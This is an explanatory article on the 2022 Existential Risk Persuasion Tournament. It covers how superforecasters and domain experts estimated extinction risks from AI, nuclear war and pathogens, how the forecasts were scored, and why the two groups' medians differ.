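# Why superforecasters and domain experts disagree about the risk of human extinction, and what that means for comparing risks

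## Who are superforecasters and domain experts, and why ask both about extinction?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a study in which 169 people estimated how likely nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers were to kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022. Some participants were superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Others were domain experts, who work professionally on one of the dangers, such as AI researchers. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert (the one in the middle when forecasts are ranked) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

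Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained in an interview why such numbers are worth collecting (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said that people who argue about policy on AI or biological weapons already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely state how big. Stating the numbers lets readers at least see where the disagreement starts. Karger compared collecting them to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s.

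### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event that someone can later check. A single forecast is hard to fault, since things with a 30% chance do happen, so researchers judge forecasters over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, then squares these differences and adds them up. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always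 scores 0.5.

Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, their expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

### The superforecasters' record

The term "superforecaster" dates from a set of tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to find the best way to collect and combine forecasts from crowds of volunteers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the questions covered more than 500 events, including changes of leadership,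 international negotiations, economic shifts and pandemics. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year.

The project chose its superforecasters by their results. At the start of the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 2,246 participants to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, with or without a short training in probability. At the end of the year, they put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams of twelve. Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, told Knowledge at Wharton that these groups were given the title of superforecasters.

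The top scorers did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if luck had produced their scores. The average Brier scores below, from Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper, are for second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.26 |
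| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained individuals were in the last. Some of that advantage came from being placed in elite teams, which gave them better colleagues to argue with. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created", and reports that they did not slide towards the average over two years.

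Superforecasters are worth asking because their accuracy has been measured. They made checkable forecasts on hundreds of questions and did better than thousands of other people. But the questions in those first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. The interval from the XPT to 2100 is about 280 times the average. The table also shows how much every group's accuracy depends on news that arrives late in the period a question is open. In 2019, Mellers and colleagues reported that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast. Frequent updating helps when the answer is a few months away, but nobody has been able to measure whether it helps when the answer is 78 years away.

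### What domain experts know

In the XPT, a domain expert is a participant with professional expertise in the risk they are forecasting. An AI researcher therefore counts as a domain expert on AI but not on nuclear war. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled the cases where the two disagreed.

Domain experts are worth asking because they know more about how a disaster could come about. This matters when there are no past cases to count, because forecasters then have to reason from causes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and kill their hosts only so far as killing helps them spread, whereas someone who builds a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible.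 The history of natural epidemics is therefore a poor guide to engineered ones.

But people who understand mechanisms have not always forecast well. In geopolitical tournaments he reported in 2005, Tetlock found that accuracy decayed fastest among people committed to one big theory who were making five-year forecasts in their own speciality. He suspected that slow feedback had let them follow the theory instead of the data. Karger acknowledged that either group in the XPT could be wrong, because superforecasters may know too little about these subjects and experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run XPT questions.

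### Why extinction is a hard case for both

The XPT's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. In a population of eight billion, that means over 800 million deaths, about thirteen times the toll of the Second World War. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed 3 to 6% of the world's population, too few to meet this definition. The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, which is fewer than one survivor for every million people alive in 2022.

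Humans have never gone extinct, so the risk cannot be estimated from how often it has happened. Ord instead uses the record of human survival. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. The risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes must therefore be far lower, and Ord argues that the record supports an upper limit below 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument does not apply to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for less than one century and with the others for even less time.

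Forecasters also lack feedback on extinction. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance will probably not live to see the result, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) modelled how accuracy might fall over time. They supposed that accuracy t years ahead equals short-run accuracy multiplied by d to the power √t. At 50 years, about 13% of the original accuracy is left if d is 0.75, and about 47% if d is 0.9. They made clear that both values were guesses, and nobody had the data to choose between them.

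Errors in small probabilities also have little effect on Brier scores. By the formula above, a forecaster who says 6% when the true chance is 1% does worse by an average of 0.005 Brier points per question. One who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% loses less than 0.0002. Detecting such differences would take a very large number of resolved questions, and extinction is a single question. Superforecasters do make finer distinctions than most people, and their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points. But most of the argument about extinction is over probabilities below 10%.

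People also judge very small probabilities inconsistently. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people give too much weight to a tiny chance when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates a great deal. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very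 unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

### Estimates before 2022, and a proposal to improve on them

The best-known earlier estimates came from one person, Ord, who published them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. He also discussed several of them with Wiblin and colleagues. He put the total risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000.

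The AI figure is the product of two judgments. Ord gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Someone who accepted the 50% but thought the chance of losing control was 2% would arrive at 1% instead of 10%. Nuclear war came out low because, as he explained in *The Precipice Revisited*, there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to human extinction. (He has since said that nuclear risk is up, citing the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.)

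Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His numbers should therefore be higher than forecasts of extinction alone, other things being equal. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him asking readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant them to convey the right order of magnitude.

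Researchers had also surveyed specialists, but without paying them for accuracy or making them defend their answers to people who disagreed. According to Karger, nobody had asked superforecasters about extinction.

In March 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed a new kind of forecasting tournament. They argued that organisers had to choose between questions that resolve quickly and questions that matter, and they wanted to connect the two. Forecasters would build trees of questions leading from near events to distant ones. One example starts with how well AI performs at software engineering by 2030, continues to world economic growth by 2045, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. A good early question is one whose answer would change people's forecasts on the later questions. Their example of a useless tree began with whether the Boston Red Sox would win the World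 Series.

For questions about the distant future, they proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also wanted to reward written explanations that moved other people's forecasts in the right direction, because they thought a probability alone would persuade few policymakers. Participants would practise estimating probabilities below 1% and compare their results with outside estimates, including Ord's.

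The authors preferred a logarithmic score to the Brier score because it better separates small probabilities. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 1.96 and 2.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

Some scholars wanted to penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a real threat to humanity is much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues rejected this because it would give forecasters a reason to inflate their numbers, and the forecasts would lose credibility. Policymakers could consider the stakes themselves once they had an honest estimate.

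In the proposal, the authors also predicted how a contest between generalists and specialists would turn out. They thought superforecasters would predict more accurately, but suspected specialists would be better at devising the early-warning questions. They also suspected specialists would be more prone to predict events that fitted their theories and slower to notice when those theories were failing. They gave even odds that mixed teams would outperform teams of only one kind.

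## How did the 2022 tournament work, and how can a forecast about 2100 be rewarded?

The XPT put much of this proposal into practice. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions covered extinction and other subjects, such as bioweapons, renewable energy and progress in AI, and several called for forecasts of the same event by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

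### Who took part

The institute recruited superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that they had either received the title in the research by Mellers and her colleagues or done very well in the company's later tournaments. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That must be the wrong way round, because her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.)

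To find experts, the organisers wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers chose the 80 with the most expertise. They classed 32 as experts in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, and another 15 as general experts on long-run threats to humanity. Seniority varied a good deal. Some of the AI researchers had published widely, while eight of the biorisk experts were graduate students. (Williams counts 14 biorisk experts instead of 12.)

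This way of recruiting favoured people who already took extinction seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their time and money, and many of them think preventing human extinction is one of the best ways to do that. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

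Going to a meetup is weak evidence of what someone believes, and people with good reason to think a risk is high may well choose to work on it. But specialists who thought extinction too unlikely to be worth studying were less likely to hear about the tournament and had less reason to apply. Williams warns against treating the XPT's biorisk experts as representative of their field.

Many of the experts also left before the end. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. The results seem to include forecasts from people who left, since the published median for extinction from AI is based on 88 superforecasters. The reader suspected that joining was a much odder choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who is used to spending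 months on forecasts. If so, the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggested testing this by giving participants a personality test.

### The four stages

In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write a rationale for each one. Some questions were optional, and participants had to answer only three of the 14 on biological risk. One participant later found a note that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes.

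In the second stage, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. Participants could now read and question their teammates' forecasts and reasons, and revise their own forecasts. This gave each group time to develop its arguments before hearing the other group's.

For the third stage, the organisers formed mixed teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other directly, and everyone could again revise their forecasts. In the fourth stage, teams exchanged arguments with other teams, and participants could revise their forecasts one last time before the tournament closed on 31 October. The institute's reported medians for the main tournament come from this final stage.

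The organisers asked each team to combine its members' rationales in a shared wiki page, which a team could finish without agreeing on a number. The page had to give the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the reasons for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement.

Most of the discussion took place in written comment threads. One participant remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. This participant often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls, but acknowledged that calls would have been harder for researchers to analyse.

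### The questions that teams did not debate

In these stages, the organisers did not let teams discuss how likely engineered or natural pathogens were to cause a catastrophe or extinction, though these were some of the most important questions. This was because their funders worried about information hazards, knowledge that could help someone do harm. A team writing the most persuasive case that an engineered pathogen could kill everyone might end up explaining how to make one.

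Participants instead gave their numbers, without rationales, in a one-off survey after the tournament. Williams reports that a survey at the start asked the same questions. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the earlier survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the later one, the source of the institute's headline figures. The expert median on engineered pathogens is therefore the middle answer of seven people, none of whom had to defend their answer to a team. Teams did debate the milder question of whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years.

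### Paying people before the answer is known

The organisers asked applicants to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their participation and accuracy. The organisers could compare forecasts about 2024 with what happened, but used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic rule. The organiser divides forecasters with good track records into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize.

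Suppose the question is whether some disaster will happen by 2100, and the five members of one team answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 10%. Their median is 1%. On the other team, Dana answers 2% and Eli answers 6%. Dana is one percentage point from that median and Eli is five, so their squared distances are 1 and 25. Dana earns more because she is closer, and the organiser can pay her the same day. Karger and colleagues used the median so that a few extreme answers would not affect the result. If the person who said 10% had said 60%, the team's mean would have risen from about 3% to 13%, but its median would still be 1%.

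According to Hadshar, the XPT used a different version, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute calls skill at these predictions "intersubjective accuracy". Suppose Farah believes the risk is 6%, and predicts a median of 1% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. If the medians turn out to be 0.5% and 3%, her squared errors are 0.25 and 1, and her own 6% forecast does not count against her.

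Under the 2021 rule, someone who thinks the other team is badly mistaken loses money by saying so. Farah, by contrast, can state her real view and still predict that others will disagree with it. The drawback is that she now earns money for predicting other people's views, and gains nothing directly by thinking harder about whether 6% is right.

In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues also suggested rewarding each explanation by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. If a reader moves from 20% to 40% and the event happens, the squared error falls from (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, so the explanation gains 0.28. If the event does not happen, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the explanation loses 0.12. This formula needs an outcome too. Without one, an organiser can see that an explanation changed readers' forecasts but not whether it made them more accurate. The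 XPT paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. Its organisers are testing whether these two skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

### Why honesty should pay

Paying people to guess each other's guesses can encourage them to look for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

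But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they all give the same answer, nobody gains by switching, so each of the three answers is a stable outcome, including 0.

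Some further assumptions rule out the lazy outcomes. Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, though not necessarily who, and the prize is big enough to be worth the effort. Everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves. The same reasoning holds for a million forecasters.

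The last of these assumptions is hard to accept for extinction, because an AI researcher in the XPT could reasonably expect a superforecaster to study the question carefully and still give a much lower probability.

The paper also has a more general model. Let θ be the true answer. A forecaster who puts in effort e obtains an estimate that is right on average, with a variance of 1/e, so more effort means smaller errors. She submits a forecast f, and the average of everyone's forecasts is f̄. Her payoff is

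U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the burden of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her guess at the truth and her guess at the others' average forecast. She has no reason to think that her own estimate or the others' estimates are too high or too low, so both guesses equal her own estimate, and she reports it.

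The prize affects how hard she works. With a very large number of forecasters, individual errors cancel out and f̄ equals θ, so her expected loss is (α + π)/e + C(e). Raising π increases her expected loss from a careless estimate, so she puts in more effort. Without a prize, her only reason to work is her own interest in the truth.

All of this requires the estimates to be right on average. If the same misleading sources lead every forecaster to estimate three percentage points too high, the forecasters will still agree and collect their prizes. Karger and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 proposal that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the method works only if each team assumes the other is trying to find the truth.

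### How the method did in a test

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes, using a different rule to award them in each group. The error scores below are relative to the group whose prizes did not depend on accuracy.

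| How people could win | Participants | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| By being closest to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| By being closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| By random draw | 433 | −0.34 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and clearly more accurate than people with no reason to try. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate ordinary people to do careful work. But the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and participants could look up recent figures for most of them. The superforecasters' forecasts were also likely to be close to the truth, which nobody can assume for forecasts about 2100.

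The same researchers also tried the method on questions that nobody can ever settle. They asked panels of superforecasters how 13 US government policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths, and rewarded them for predicting each other's estimates. Their estimates converged, but every panelist was a superforecaster, so the study could not show what happens when people with very different backgrounds predict each other's estimates.

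### When it rewards knowing your own circle

The 2021 paper lists several ways the method can fail. For example, a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to copy their bias. To prevent this, the paper recommends using only people with strong track records, whom everyone can expect to be well calibrated. The XPT could not fully follow this advice, because the organisers had chosen the experts for their knowledge rather than their accuracy.

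Forecasters may also ignore something they know if they doubt that the other team knows it. Suppose Dana has read an important article in a language few people speak, and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so she should use it if whoever finds it would tell the rest of the team. She would have less reason to use it in a field with few specialists, or if the other team's members rarely read each other's notes.

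Friends on opposite teams could agree on what answers to give. Karger and colleagues recommend anonymity, monitoring and more than two teams to prevent this. Anonymous usernames make collusion harder, but forecasters can still use what they know about each other. Someone who has spent years discussing forecasts with other superforecasters may know roughly what they will say about AI without having thought about AI any more carefully than an outsider.

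The XPT results are consistent with this explanation. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but Hadshar reports that they were better only at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. She points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so their higher scores may not mean that they are more accurate in general. This matters because participants with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk.

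Familiarity may not be the full explanation. If it were, we might expect experts to have been better than superforecasters at predicting experts' views, but they weren't. However, the experts came from several fields, and an AI researcher may know no more than a superforecaster about what nuclear specialists think.

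## How far apart were the two groups on each risk?

Domain experts gave higher median forecasts than superforecasters for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens. For natural pathogens, they gave a higher chance of extinction but a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. The medians below are for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams.

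| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes | – | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

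For non-human causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, Hadshar gives only the superforecasters' medians. The expert figures come from a different group for each risk: about 30 AI experts for AI, 13 nuclear experts for nuclear risk, and seven biorisk experts for pathogens.

The rows do not add up to the totals. The superforecasters' extinction medians for the five causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for all causes is 1%. The organisers asked about the total separately, and medians need not add up anyway. Suppose three people each name a different cause of extinction, give it a 3% chance, and give every other cause 0%. The median for each cause is then 0%, but the median total is 3%.

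### Percentage points and ratios

The gap between the two groups in percentage points is wider for AI than for any other single cause, at 9.9 points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the gap is only one point, but the experts' estimate is 100 times the superforecasters'. Their extinction estimates differ by a factor of about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war.

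The Forecasting Research Institute described nuclear war as the risk on which the groups were most similar, but this also depends on the measure. The experts' median forecast for nuclear catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', a smaller ratio than for AI or engineered pathogens. In percentage points, though, the groups are closer on catastrophe from engineered pathogens (2.2 points apart) than from nuclear war (4 points).

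The gap in percentage points shows how much more danger one group sees, but the ratio is a better guide to how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a factor equal to how many times more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A superforecaster would need evidence with a factor of about 8 to move from 0.38% to 3% on AI. Moving from 0.01% to 1% on engineered pathogens would take a factor of about 100.

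The 100-fold figure is fragile, however, because it rests on only seven experts. In the survey at the start of the tournament, according to Williams, the superforecasters' median was about ten times higher and the experts' slightly lower, so the ratio was then nearer 10 than 100. (This change was not due to people dropping out, since it also appears among those who answered both surveys.)

Seven answers are also too few to show much about what biorisk experts in general would think. If we draw seven people at random from a large population, the chance that all of them fall on the same side of its median is 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%, so the range from the lowest answer to the highest contains the population's median 98.4% of the time. If we leave out the highest and lowest answers, the remaining range contains the median 87.5% of the time. A 95% interval would have to cover nearly the whole range,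 even if the seven experts were a random sample, which they were not.

### Wider gaps for worse outcomes

The two groups disagreed more as the outcome became more severe. Among the nuclear forecasts, those for 2030 show this most clearly. Experts gave a 4.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event, and superforecasters gave 4%. For a nuclear catastrophe the figures were 1% and 0.5%, and for extinction 0.02% and 0.001%. The experts' forecast was about 1.1 times the superforecasters' for the first outcome, 2 times for catastrophe and 20 times for extinction. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question.

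The institute suggests the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Participants also pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets.

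The groups disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and about whether it would go on to kill almost everyone. We can roughly separate these by dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median. For nuclear war by 2100, this gives about 7% for experts and 2% for superforecasters, so the sevenfold gap on extinction is a twofold gap on catastrophe multiplied by a nearly fourfold gap on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For engineered pathogens, the second gap is about 27-fold (33% against 1.25%). For AI, it is only 1.4-fold (25% against 18%), while the gap on catastrophe is 5.6-fold. These are ratios of medians, so they need not match any one participant's view, but they suggest that the disagreement about AI was mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

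The experts' answers on biological risk are also hard to reconcile. They put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 100 times the superforecasters' figure, yet their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. They did expect more attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, 3.4 against the superforecasters' 2. The groups gave similar figures for deadly laboratory leaks, 0.5 events for experts and 0.68 for superforecasters.

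Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with those for particular pathways, or the experts may have been thinking of a pathway the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The different dates could also matter, since the extinction forecasts run to 2100.

### The AI gap in 2030, 2050 and 2100

Hadshar reports forecasts of extinction from AI for three dates.

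| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.07 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.62 |

For later dates, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts is smaller but the difference in percentage points is larger, so whether the forecasts converge or diverge depends on the measure. The 200-fold ratio for 2030 is between one chance in 5,000 and one in a million, and few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart.

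If the groups had disagreed only about the size of a constant yearly risk, the ratio between their forecasts would have stayed about the same at every date. Their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe nearly fit this pattern. The medians for 2100 were 8% and 4%, which at a constant yearly risk imply about 0.85% and 0.42% by the end of 2030. The actual medians for 2030 were 1% and 0.5%, and the ratio stayed near 2 throughout.

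Both groups expected the risk from AI to rise, but superforecasters expected it to come later. The experts' median forecast for 2050 was 37% of their median for 2100, compared with 8% for superforecasters. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when dangerous AI might arrive. This fits with another result: superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts for 2100 when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. But the two groups' medians for 2100 were still eight-fold apart.

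### Experts from other fields

Nuclear specialists may give higher estimates of nuclear risk because of what they know about nuclear weapons, or because people who join a tournament on extinction tend to be worried about it. Comparing nuclear specialists with the tournament's other experts helps separate these explanations. The institute made this comparison for nuclear risk and also surveyed college graduates who were not in the tournament. Its medians for 2100 are below.

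| Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential-risk experts | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| College graduates | 478 | 10% | 2% |

The three groups of experts gave very similar estimates for catastrophe. Specialist knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore cannot explain much of the difference between experts and superforecasters on that question, unless the specialists had persuaded the other experts. On extinction, the estimate from experts in other fields fell between those of the superforecasters and the nuclear experts, while general existential-risk experts gave the highest estimate of the three expert groups. This may reflect what they have learned from studying extinction or the concern that led them to study it, but we cannot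 tell which from the medians.

College graduates gave the highest estimates. But they answered a survey without the months of discussion that tournament participants had, and their extinction estimates changed enormously with the format of the question.

### Disagreement within each group

A median doesn't show how much a group's members disagree. Hadshar also gives figures for the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts. Among AI experts this was only five people, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, so at least three of them gave a figure below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. At least half of all the AI experts gave 3% or more. Some AI experts' estimates were therefore more than twelve times as high as others', a wider gap than the eight-fold one between the two groups' medians.

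The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, so the medians of the two top fifths differed by less than a factor of three. But good scorers tended to give lower estimates, so we can't infer from these five experts how common such low forecasts were among the other experts.

Some of this spread came from different starting points. To estimate the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, teams looked at how often this had happened before. Williams reports that they usually put the historical rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, depending on the period and the epidemics they counted. Over 78 years, the lower rate gives a chance of about 7.5% and the higher about 32%. Most forecasters thought modern medicine had reduced the risk, so the experts' median was only 8.14% and the superforecasters' 3.63%.

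Forecasters had even less to start from when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some then used the rule of three: if something has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. (If the chance is p, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) With 77 years of data, the upper limit is 3.9% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the rule excludes almost nothing, and forecasters had to rely on their judgment of near misses, leaders and nuclear winter.

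### What the confidence intervals measure

The organisers published a 95% confidence interval for each median, calculated by bootstrapping. For the superforecasters, this means drawing 88 forecasts at random from the group's 88, allowing repeats, and recording the median of the draw. After thousands of draws, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these medians.

A reader commented on the institute's announcement that the intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow. The upper end was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain experts and for experts in other fields, and five times for general existential-risk experts. Another reader replied that the intervals show how precisely the study estimates a group's median and do not include each forecaster's own uncertainty. If 60 of 88 people answer exactly 1%, almost every random resample of the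 answers has a median of 1%, so the interval is very narrow even if all 60 are guessing. Rounding to familiar numbers makes such identical answers more likely.

The interval is also calculated as if the forecasts were independent, but participants had spent months reading their teammates' arguments. If a persuasive member moves a whole team, those forecasts carry less information than the same number of separate opinions, and the interval will be too narrow. The gaps on different risks are not independent either, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

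Outside reviewers raised related objections in two reviews of the tournament's working paper, which The Unjournal published in the summer of 2024. The first was *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the reviewers' suggestions with the paper's journal version. According to that comparison, *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers thought the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, and they wanted estimates of how far forecasts depended on one another, formal statistical inference and better ways of combining forecasts.

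One way researchers could test whether the gap might be due to chance is to shuffle the labels "expert" and "superforecaster" among the participants many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers combine the forecasts, because a few very worried members will raise a group's mean much more than its median.

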